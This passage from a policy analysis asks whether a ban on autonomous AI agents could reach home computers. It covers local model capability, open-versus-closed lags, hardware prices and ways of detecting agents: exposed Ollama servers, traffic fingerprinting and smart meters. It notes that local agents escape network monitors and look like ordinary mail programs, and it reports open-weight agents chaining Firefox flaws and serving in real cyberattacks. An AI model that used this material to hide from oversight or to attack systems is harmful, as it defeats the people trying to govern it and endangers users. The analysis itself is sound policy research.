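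For 88.7% of the queries, at least one of the local models answered correctly. To match that rate, a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.4% correctly, and the smallest Qwen model tested answered 49.6%. For the ChatGPT messages, "correct" meant that another language model judged the answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model.

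Choosing the best of many answers after seeing the results can raise a score a great deal. If 20 programs guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models do much better than guessing and share many of their mistakes, so this example doesn't measure the effect in the study, but it shows why 71.4% is the better guide to what one person could expect from one model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge the selection effect and use it to explain why the local models as a group beat the best of three leading cloud models on some tests.

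The study's main measure, intelligence per watt, is the share of correct answers divided by the average power used. It rose 5.3-fold from the best local model and machine of 2023 to those of 2025. The share of correct answers from a single model rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1. The published figures imply that average power fell from about 290 to 170 watts, the remaining factor of 1.7. Saad-Falcon and colleagues credit the factor of 3.1 to better models and the factor of 1.7 to better hardware.

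Data centres still run the same models more efficiently. One data-centre chip delivered 1.4 times as much intelligence per watt as the Mac, and handling 64 queries at once made it 11 to 20 times more energy-efficient than handling them one at a time. A home user with one agent can't spread the energy used to read the weights across many queries like this. People who run models at home accept this inefficiency for privacy or control, and a ban on autonomous AI that cloud companies obeyed would give them another reason to do so.

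The 88.7% figure is weak evidence of how well agents would perform, because each query needed only one reply. In an agent loop, each step builds on earlier results, so one mistake can make every later step wrong. An agent that succeeded at each step 88.7% of the time and could not repair errors would complete a 20-step task about 9% of the time. Real agents can correct some mistakes, and many steps are easier than an exam question, so their success rate could be much higher. The main experiments also limited inputs to 32,000 characters, far less than an agent may accumulate during a long task.

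An appendix to the study reports a small test of agents on 165 general research tasks and 80 tasks that involved typing commands into a computer. MiniMax-M2.5, another Chinese open-weight model, completed 14.2% of the research tasks and 37.5% of the command tasks on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. On a server with eight H100s, without the quantization it needed to fit on the Mac, it completed 16.4% and 39.7%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The server was about 11 times faster, so moving the agent to a personal computer reduced its speed much more than its ability to complete tasks.

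Qwen3-235B, the model that set the standard for the chat queries, completed only 5.5% of the research tasks, even on the server, so being good at chat evidently did not make it a good agent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the appendix as a sanity check and say that 245 tasks are too few for firm conclusions.

### Prices in 2026

The RTX 5090 cost $1,999 when it went on sale in January 2025 (TechSpot, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090*). By September 2026, the cheapest one in Germany cost more than €5,200, about two and a half times its list price (TweakTown, *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000*, 2026). *Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump up to 30% in South Korea* (Khullar, 2026) linked the increase there to the higher cost of making chips and graphics memory.

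The RTX 5090 has also been hard to find. In October, NVIDIA denied that it had discontinued the card, but demand and the needs of AI data centres were keeping supplies tight, according to Lilly (2026) in *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?*. In November, TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* found that neither company had desktops with the card readily available. Amazon had one card for $7,679.80, nearly four times the launch price.

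These prices probably discourage many people from buying a computer for local AI. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also warn that lasting increases in memory prices could delay the arrival of larger models on home machines. Such increases would especially affect mixture-of-experts models, which gain speed by using more memory.

High prices don't affect the cards that people already own, though. Osman says that an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 that once ran Llama 2, can now run Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion weights. He also cites a study of 51 open models, which found that the number of weights needed for a given test score halved about every three and a half months. That study used standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, so the hardware requirements for a useful agent may be falling more slowly. But if the trend holds even roughly, cards sold before the shortage will be able to run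 better agents each year, whatever new cards cost.

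## How capable local agents are, and whether a ban could ignore them

An agent's capability on a home machine depends mostly on the model the machine can hold. Phones and ordinary laptops can hold models with up to about 8 billion weights, and a high-end gaming card can hold models with 30 to 40 billion. The strongest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of weights and need a small server or an expensive workstation. To leave home users alone, a government could exempt all of this hardware or only the weaker machines. Its choice would depend partly on how much less capable the models on each class of machine are than the best closed models, whose weights stay on their developers' servers.

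### How far open models trail closed ones

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that can run on a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. Its researchers calculated that, at about 4 bits per weight, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 could hold a model with up to 28 billion weights and the RTX 5090 one with up to 40 billion. They fitted one trend line to the scores of the best models within these limits and another to the scores of the best models overall. The average gap between the lines was 6.3 months on an index of several tests, just over 7 months on each of two exams, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

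For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights, answered 74% of the questions correctly on a difficult science exam in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. The limit of 40 billion weights is too high for agents that work with long texts, because Epoch AI left room for only 8,000 tokens. An agent that has to hold a week's email in its context would need a smaller model or a graphics card with more memory.

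More recent scores suggest that the gap has not closed for models that fit on a graphics card. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. In February 2026, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, scored 144.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 in March 2025, when it was the best model on the index, according to a separate table from Epoch AI. The lag is therefore about 11 months. This estimate compares two scores rather than two trends, and the Qwen score has an uncertainty range of 141 to 151. A quantized copy on a home computer might also do slightly worse than the version Alibaba hosts.

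The largest open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind, counting from the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The average lag was six months if the open model had to score higher outright. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and companies do not always release their best closed models.

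There is less evidence for phones and laptops, and it is older. Epoch AI's 2025 data include a model with 8 billion weights that DeepSeek distilled from R1 that May. It matched OpenAI's o1-mini, released eight months earlier, on the science exam and GPT-4o, released a year earlier, on a broader exam.

Several groups have also measured the lag in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives 4 to 7 months for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

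A Lyptus Research study, covered by The Decoder, estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 5.7 months. Lyptus also found that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete, measured by how long a human would need, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On those figures, the best open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can.

| Hardware the models need | What the estimate compares | Date | Lag in months |
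|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or ordinary laptop | One model's scores on two exams, from Epoch AI's data | May 2025 | 8 to 12 |
| One gaming card | Trends on four measures, by Epoch AI | August 2025 | 6 to 12 |
| One gaming card | Two scores on Epoch AI's index | February 2026 | About 11 |
| Small server or more | Best open and closed models on Epoch AI's index | May 2026 | 4 |
| Small server or more | Cyber tasks, by AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
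| Small server or more | Cyber index, by Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

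### Why good scores may not make a good agent

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than the lag in benchmark scores. Its own data are consistent with this. Microsoft's Phi-4, with about 15 billion weights, scored 57.5% on the science exam and 71% on the broader exam, while Google's older Gemma 2, with 27 billion, scored 36% and 57%. But Gemma 2 has the higher rating on LM Arena, where ordinary users judge the answers.

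Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has even more uneven scores. It did about as well as o1-mini on the science exam but scored 52% on the broader one, close to a leading 2023 model's 50%. Tuning could explain this, but so could the model's size. Training a small model to reason step by step can help it with science problems, but it still has little room to store facts.

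A high score on Epoch AI's index does not guarantee a useful agent. A July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B scores 145.8, slightly above the card-sized Qwen 3.5 Flash, but Qwen3-235B did badly in a small test of agents by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. The test may have used a different version, and newer models have had more training as agents.

The British tests also suggest that open models fall further behind closed models on longer tasks. AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks and a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from four months earlier. On the long attack, it kept pace with that model until step 11 and then stalled, matching a closed model from almost seven months earlier.

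AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test models on. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of the plan.

Neither of the open models AISI tested fits on a gaming card. A model small enough to fit would probably stall earlier in the simulated attack, but not mainly for lack of computing power. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens, which an RTX 5090 running a model with 27 billion weights could read in about 15 hours at the speed assumed for the inbox agent.

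### How many machines could run a strong agent

The estimate of 70 to 80 million AI-capable PCs and Macs in the United States covers machines with very different abilities. Dunnmon and colleagues count about 40 million Macs with Apple's own chips, 20 to 25 million PCs with NVIDIA's RTX graphics, and 10 to 15 million newer PCs with other AI chips. They estimate that roughly 210 million PCs and Macs are in use, so about a third have a chip that speeds up AI. They got the RTX figure by assuming that a quarter of the world's 100 million RTX machines are in the United States. They say the whole estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

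Most of these machines could run a small chatbot, but far fewer could run a strong agent. Qwen3.6-27B needs about 24 GB of fast memory to work with a long text. Many RTX cards have 8 GB, and only the top models in recent generations of NVIDIA's desktop gaming cards have 24 GB or more. Apple sold its cheapest Macs with 8 GB until late 2024.

If we guess that one RTX machine in twenty and one Mac in ten has enough memory, that would be about 1 million PCs and 4 million Macs, or roughly 7% of the AI-capable machines and 2% of all American computers. Many of the Macs would also be slow. Apple's basic M4 chip reads 120 GB of memory per second, so it could produce at most 8 tokens per second with this model. The 200,000-token task that takes a gaming card about an hour would take the Mac at least seven hours.

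Machines that can run the best open-weight models are rarer still. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 with 320 billion weights. Z.ai published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. At 4.5 bits each, they take up 180 GB, nearly the combined memory of six RTX 5090 cards. A developer who writes as jyn estimates that suitable hardware costs $5,000 to $15,000. Most households could not afford that, but a small business or a criminal group could.

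The number of people who run agents on such machines is much harder to estimate. Download counts are unreliable because one person may download a model many times, or download it once and copy it to several computers. Counts of installed agent programs are unreliable too, because a program on a laptop may send every request to a model in a data centre. Even people who choose open-weight models often run them in data centres. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, first became popular under another name on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting the models.

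So an enforcer could not infer the number of violations from the number of capable computers. If 1% of the 5 million machines in the example ran an unapproved agent, the United States would have 50,000 violators, and an enforcer checking every AI-capable machine would examine about 1,500 computers for each violator.

### The case for leaving home devices alone

These numbers make an exemption attractive. A government could enforce the ban against AI companies, cloud providers and large businesses, which run the strongest agents, and accept that some people will run weaker ones at home. It would not have to search millions of computers. New dangers would also usually appear first in data centres, where officials could study them.

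The lag would also give defenders time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave trusted defenders early access, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the five-month gap is close to Epoch AI's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag for cyber skills.

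An autonomy ban might end defenders' head start. Mythos Preview is useful to them partly because it can search for flaws without a person approving each step. If the ban applied to defenders, they would have to slow their agents down or stop using them, while people who ignored the law could keep running theirs. An exemption for home devices would therefore need a matching exemption, or a fast licence, for security work.

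Another argument for tolerance is that a cap on training would stop dangerous models from reaching home computers. Whether it would depends on how low the cap is. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed every model with a training estimate in Epoch AI's published table, including xAI's Grok 4, which has a speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That limit would not have kept any of today's open-weight models off the internet.

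The 10²⁴ FLOP training limit in MIRI's proposed treaty would have blocked nearly all the best local models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Even Qwen2.5-14B, which fits easily on a gaming graphics card, took 1.6 × 10²⁴. Google's Gemma 2 9B, which would have been legal at 4.3 × 10²³, scores 119.5 on the index, a little below OpenAI's original GPT-4. A cap this strict would keep home agents much weaker than they could otherwise become, but it would not affect models people have already downloaded.

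An exemption would also have to define "home device". If it covered everything too small to require registration under MIRI's treaty, it would include the workstation that can probably run GLM-5.2, one of the best open-weight models.

A limit of 64 GB of accelerator memory would exempt every computer with a single gaming card and cover most servers that could run GLM-5.3 Flash at a useful speed. It would also cover some Macs bought for video editing. The limit would need regular revision because models with a given ability keep getting smaller.

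### What open-weight agents have already done

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a summary of an experiment at Epoch AI, is the clearest demonstration of what an open-weight agent can do. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the change appears in the public source code before the update reaches users. An attacker can read the change, work out what the flaw was and use it against people who still have the old version.

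Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build a web page that, when opened in Firefox, would read a file from the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The agent could use only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

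The agent had to do much more than exploit a published flaw. In one attempt, it found a way to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections blocked access to the file. The agent diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and combined several weaknesses until the attack worked. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in late October.

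The $1,000 price excludes the setup. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on similar attacks against Google Chrome, none of which succeeded. The experiment shows that a capable open-weight agent can repeat an attack cheaply once someone has done the setup, at least against one major browser.

Ament and colleagues paid companies to run GLM-5.3 rather than running it on local hardware. No company refused a request, although the researchers had described the work as a security exercise. A ban that required those companies to block unapproved agents could therefore have stopped this attack without restricting personal computers. That would work only if providers abroad also complied.

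An attacker could move the work to a private server, but it would probably take longer there. If the attacker's machine were 11 times slower than a data-centre server, as the Mac was in tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the fastest Firefox attack would take five and a half days, and a 48-hour attack would take more than three weeks. Firefox now ships updates every week, so many of the attacks would be finished too late to work on up-to-date browsers. This comparison is rough, since the model and hardware would differ.

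The Firefox results also weaken the argument that defenders can rely on stronger models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how better models, and better ways of using them, transformed the search for Firefox flaws within a few months. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, so the danger from published fixes was already known. GLM-5.3 still broke into every version tested that autumn. Mozilla had to find and fix flaws and deliver each update before anyone could exploit the flaws, while an attacker needed only one that still worked.

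Real attackers are using open models too. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that, in early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws.

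Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining free hacking programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models or whether any ran them on their own machines. Since a hosted open model costs very little, many attackers would have no reason to buy a server.

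According to the NCSC, the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker, but they made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, and the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily, though future programs may be stealthier. The attacks are fairly good evidence that open-weight agents already do harm. They are only weak evidence that searching home computers would reduce it, because hacking is already illegal and a person willing to break into a government's network is unlikely to obey a ban on autonomous AI.

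### Many small machines

An exemption for each home device would also cover a thousand devices working for the same person. Dunnmon and colleagues estimate that America's AI-capable PCs and Macs together have 30 to 40% as much raw computing speed for inference as its data centres. They assume that an average home device performs 150 trillion simple operations per second, compared with 2,000 trillion for a data-centre chip, and that the country has about five times as many of these home devices as data-centre chips.

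That speed is hard to use for a single large model. The model's parts would have to sit on different computers, and each token would have to pass between them over the internet. It is much easier to give every computer its own small model and its own copy of the task. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then:

chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

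An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 300. Repeated attempts help someone who needs only one success, such as a thief trying stolen passwords or a hacker probing many companies. They are much less useful for the inbox agent, because its owner would have to clean up after hundreds of failures.

The formula also overstates what identical agents can do. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so if a step is beyond the model, running more copies won't help. The stronger agents in AISI's test got further into the network because they could complete steps that weaker ones could not. Large numbers of small agents are therefore a bigger concern for fraud, spam and routine hacking than for the most difficult attacks. Three hundred attempts also give the target's security staff many more chances to notice something than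 one attempt does.

### When home computers could matter for training

MIRI's researchers worry about home computers for a different reason. They argue that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, a prohibited training run that now takes a large cluster would eventually fit on a few chips, and later on an ordinary PC. After five years, the run would need 3⁵, or 243, times less computation. The table applies this rate to a run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, assuming that chips run at their rated speed and that home computers get no faster.

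| Years from now | FLOP for the same result | Time on one H100 | Time on a typical home PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 32 years | About 100 to 300 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 11 years | 33 to 100 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 14 months | 4 to 11 years |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 7 weeks | 5 to 15 months |

By the fifth year, the run would also fall below 10²² FLOP, the level at which the treaty would begin to require approval, so governments would have to keep lowering the limits. A training run as large as GPT-5's, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take longer to come within reach. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, it would be eight or nine years before a typical home PC could repeat that run within a year.

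Epoch AI's data give some support for the assumed rate. GPT-4, released in early 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released less than two years later, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ and scored higher on the index. If the two had scored the same, the training computation needed to reach that score would have fallen by a factor of about 2.9 a year. A more recent pair suggests a faster decline. GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, slightly outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released ten months earlier, and used less than a seventh of the estimated training computation.

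Two pairs do not establish a trend, and comparisons like these can understate the computation that training requires. Developers often distil newer models from older, larger ones, and the smaller model's total excludes the computation used to train the larger one. If a treaty stopped companies from training larger models, developers would have no new, stronger models to distil from, and progress in small models might slow.

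The rate might also change because researchers find better training methods partly by running large experiments, which the treaty would forbid. The treaty would also restrict some of the research itself. Methods that save a lot of computation in a huge run may save much less in a small one. If the computation required only halved each year, it would be 32 times smaller after five years, and a home PC would still need 3 to 9 years for the run. If it fell fourfold each year, the run would take 5 to 15 weeks by then.

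Memory is another obstacle, which the table leaves out. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer must track how it is adjusting each weight as well as the weight itself. Training a model with 27 billion weights this way would need about 430 GB, even though a quantized copy runs on a 24 GB card. Programs can reduce this or move some of the data to slower storage, but then training takes longer. The forecast is therefore more convincing for small servers than for ordinary PCs.

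Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could or should monitor consumer computers, so they would rather act while home computers are still too slow to matter, by restricting research that makes training cheaper. A ban on autonomous AI would not have that time, because home computers can already run agents. If the ban exempted home computers and nothing limited training, people could run agents at home about a year after similar models appeared in data centres. An exemption would be much easier to defend if governments also limited training, or if the ban aimed to control only the strongest agents.

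## What can be seen from outside the device

A government that did not exempt home computers would have to find the agents running on them, and the least intrusive way is to look from outside the home. A computer running a local agent may accept connections from strangers on the internet, usually exchanges data with websites or mail servers, and always draws electricity. Outsiders can record all of this. But computers used lawfully do the same things, so the records are useful only if an enforcer can tell which computers are running a banned agent.

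### Model servers open to the internet

Many people run local models with Ollama, a free program that loads a model and answers requests from other software. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to other machines, sometimes to any machine on the internet.

Researchers find open servers by trying to connect to huge numbers of internet addresses and recording what responds. *Silent Brothers* describes such a scan by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). The most common models had 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the storage formats used about 4 bits per weight, which means many of the models would fit on a gaming card.

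It is unclear how many of the hosts were in homes. When SentinelLABS sorted them by type of network, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, a group that includes home internet providers. A second method put 32% on telecom and residential networks and 32% with the largest cloud companies. By these two methods, roughly 56,000 to 98,000 hosts were on networks that include home connections, though some were probably in offices. Depending on the method, 16% to 19% of all hosts could not be classified.

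Just over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling. Ollama lists this capability when a model can produce requests for tools in the right format, so the 48% would include a family that used such a model only as a chatbot. SentinelLABS takes the figure as a sign that owners had set up their hosts to act on other systems, but the listing doesn't show that anyone has connected a tool, let alone left an agent loop running.

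The scan also misses most of what an enforcer would be looking for. The inbox agent can run on the same computer as its model, so it works with Ollama's default setting and would never appear in the scan. Machines that do appear are more likely to be shared servers, rented cloud computers or computers exposed by mistake. The scan covered only Ollama, although other programs do the same job.

The count is therefore a lower bound on the number of machines running local models, and the machines it includes are a biased sample. Even the lower bound is a little uncertain, because home internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so one computer could be counted several times. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once, while about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of all sightings. The count also depends heavily on the search method. TechInformed mentions a 2025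 study by the network company Cisco that used a different search service and found only about 1,100 exposed Ollama servers.

An enforcer who found a suspicious host could ask the internet provider which customer had its IP address at the time. In most countries today, the answer would lead to someone running a lawful program.

### Network traffic

A home's internet provider carries all the traffic between the home's computers and the internet. Encryption hides the contents of most of this traffic, but the provider can still see the size, direction and timing of each packet, and usually something about where it is going.

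An agent that uses a cloud model contacts the model's provider at every step. Some of these connections are easy to recognise by their destination, but the destination doesn't show whether an agent or a chatbot made them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, points out that network traffic shows a connection to an AI service but not which program opened it.

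The pattern of packets can also show which agent someone is using and what it is doing. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic between users and 50 cloud agents, then trained a neural network on the number and size of the packets in short slices of time. A text conversation produced a fairly even flow, while a web search produced one burst when the agent retrieved pages and another when it summarised them. The network identified the type of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and the agent with 86.7%. Its scores fell slightly when the researchers added agents absent from its training data.

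*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collected 60,000 exchanges with ten language models. Its classifier identified the correct model 97.7% of the time using only packet sizes and timing. That accuracy is impressive for eavesdropping but less so for enforcement, because the classifier always chose from ten known models and never had to decide whether a connection involved AI at all. Neither study measured how often its method would mistake a video call or a software update for an AI agent.

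When the model is local, the agent program sends its requests to another program on the same computer, or to a small server in the next room, so this traffic doesn't reach the internet provider. Canale and Soulis say that a network monitor does not detect local models at all. The exception is when someone away from home sends requests to a model on their home server, because those exchanges cross the internet. Pouryousef and colleagues' results might apply to such exchanges, since the ten models in their study were open-weight and ran on the researchers' own server.

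A local agent may still be detectable from the websites it visits. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied programs that research a question by searching the web, reading many pages and writing a report. These agents contacted 70 to 140 domains per question, in dense bursts. The researchers gave a language model the domain names and timings that an internet provider could see, and asked it to guess the user's question.

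The guesses were often close. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.77 for matching the purpose of the original question and about 0.74 for matching the kind of source it called for. The test used only 20 questions, and another language model did the scoring. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with open-weight models inside the agent, the purpose score fell only to about 0.74, which makes sense because the trail depends on which sites the agent visits, not on where its model runs.

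So a research agent at home could be fairly conspicuous to its owner's internet provider. How conspicuous depends on what else the household does online, which Jeong and colleagues did not measure. They contrast the agents' bursts with the more sporadic browsing of humans, which is probably fair for one person reading one page at a time. But several people and a dozen devices may share a home connection, and a single news page can load adverts and trackers from dozens of domains. The agent with the highest domain count in the study was the only one whose records included adverts and trackers.

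The experiment also assumed that the provider could read domain names. Canale and Soulis note that a newly published internet standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the server's name when a connection opens. The server's IP address can still identify it in some cases, but many sites share addresses.

The inbox agent would be much harder to pick out than a research agent. It contacts one mail service and one calendar, as an ordinary mail program does every few minutes. Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twin" for a program that behaves just like an agent but connects to a service unrelated to AI. Their method separates agents from their twins mainly by checking whether the program connects to a known AI service. An agent that uses a local model doesn't connect to one, so it and its twin can look identical to the provider.

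Even websites, which see what a visitor clicks and types, may struggle to tell AI agents from people and older kinds of bot. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) says it is still unclear whether agents behave observably differently from either. An autonomy ban adds another problem, because an email the user approved with a click produces the same traffic as one nobody checked.

The other trace on the network is the download of the model. The 15 GB file for the 27-billion-weight model in the earlier example would take about 20 minutes to download on a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Many video games are several times larger, so size alone is weak evidence, and an enforcer would look at the source. Canale and Soulis's catalogue of 184 AI-related internet destinations includes two for model downloads, Ollama's library and Hugging Face. They mark Hugging Face as a site that people also use for other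 things.

A 15 GB transfer from Ollama's library is good evidence that someone in the house obtained a model, but it does not show what they did with it. The transfer happens only once, so anyone who downloaded the file before the ban could run it for years without producing another record.

### Electricity

A smart meter records how much electricity a whole household uses. It typically takes a reading every 5, 15 or 30 minutes, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group.

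Engineers have long tried to work out from a household's total power use which appliances are running. The basic method, as *A Comprehensive Review on the NILM Algorithms for Energy Disaggregation* (2021) explains, looks for sudden steps. When a kettle goes on, power use jumps by an amount typical of kettles, and it drops by the same amount when the water boils. Software can match these steps against a library of known appliances, but it needs frequent readings. Most studies use data taken every few seconds, and very few have tried much slower rates, according to *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* (2023). A 15-minute reading averages the kettle's three minutes of use with the other twelve, which hides the steps.

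An RTX 5090 running at its full 575 watts adds about 0.14 kilowatt-hours to each 15-minute meter reading. An hour of either inference or a demanding game on the card would raise four readings in a row by up to that much. Appliance identification only determines which appliance is on, so it would not distinguish between two activities that use the same card.

More frequent readings might distinguish an agent from a game, because a game's power use follows the action on the screen, whereas an agent's might drop whenever it waits for a website and rise again when the model resumes. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe could recognise inference, but it measured a single chip, while a household meter measures the fridge, the heating and everything else together. Even a perfect reading would not distinguish an agent from a lawful chatbot.

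Long-running use is easier to see than a single hour of use. The table shows how much electricity various loads would use in 30 days, assuming the graphics cards run at full power and the car uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours per mile.

| Load | Kilowatt-hours in 30 days |
|---|---|
| The example agent task, once a day | 16 |
| Three hours of gaming a day on one RTX 5090 | 52 |
| An electric car driven 1,000 miles | 300 |
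| A 1,500-watt heater, eight hours a day | 360 |
| One RTX 5090 running an agent day and night | 414 |
| Eight RTX 5090s running day and night | 3,312 |

One card working around the clock uses about as much electricity as a heater or an electric car. A utility could notice a server with eight cards from the monthly bill, but large houses with electric heating or air conditioning can use as much.

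Sacramento's public utility has already tried this kind of search, for cannabis. For about a decade, it looked through customers' records for homes that used enough electricity to suggest indoor growing, and passed more than 33,000 tips to police. The threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. One of the utility's analysts admitted using 3,500 kilowatt-hours in a month. These details come from EFF, which helped represent residents who sued. One of them used a lot of electricity because of a spinal injury. Sheriff's deputies came to his home, wrongly accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him when he refused a search.

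Nobody can turn the 33,000 into a false-positive rate without a count of how many tips led to a real growing operation. But the programme is a fair guide to how a search for home AI might go, though home AI would be harder to detect. A home with nothing else switched on would need almost seven RTX 5090s running constantly to reach even the lowest threshold.

A California judge eventually ended the programme. The police had asked for data on all 650,000 customers without evidence of any particular crime. The court held that this was not an investigation and that it broke a state privacy law. The court dismissed a separate claim under the state constitution, as EFF acknowledges.

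### When collecting the signals counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and courts have had to decide whether it covers signals that leave a home by themselves. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). A federal investigator suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana indoors, which usually requires powerful lamps. In January 1992, he and a colleague scanned the house from a parked car with a thermal imager and found that the garage roof and a side wall were unusually hot. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and utility bills, and officers found more than 100 plants.

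The Supreme Court decided, five to four, that the scan itself was a search. Its rule covers devices "not in general public use" that reveal details of a home the government could not otherwise have learned without entering. Using one without a warrant is presumptively unreasonable. The dissenting judges argued that the heat had already left the house, and that the officers had merely drawn an inference from something exposed to the public.

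The rule would probably protect a home AI user as well, but thermal cameras that attach to a phone now cost about $200, so a court might decide that they are in general public use and that the rule no longer applies. Thermal cameras would be of little help to an enforcer anyway. A graphics card turns nearly all its electricity into heat, but a 575-watt card gives off less than half as much as an ordinary electric heater.

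In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, extended the reasoning to smart meters. The city of Naperville, Illinois, which owns its electricity utility, recorded every home's use at 15-minute intervals, kept the data for up to three years and did not let residents opt out. The court held that this was a search because the readings could show when people slept, ate and went out. It rejected the city's argument that customers had shared the data voluntarily by buying electricity, writing that "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all".

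Naperville still won, because the court found the search reasonable. Utility staff collected the readings to run the grid, and the city had promised not to give them to the police without a warrant or court order. Residents also faced little risk of prosecution over their electricity use. The judges warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave law enforcement easier access.

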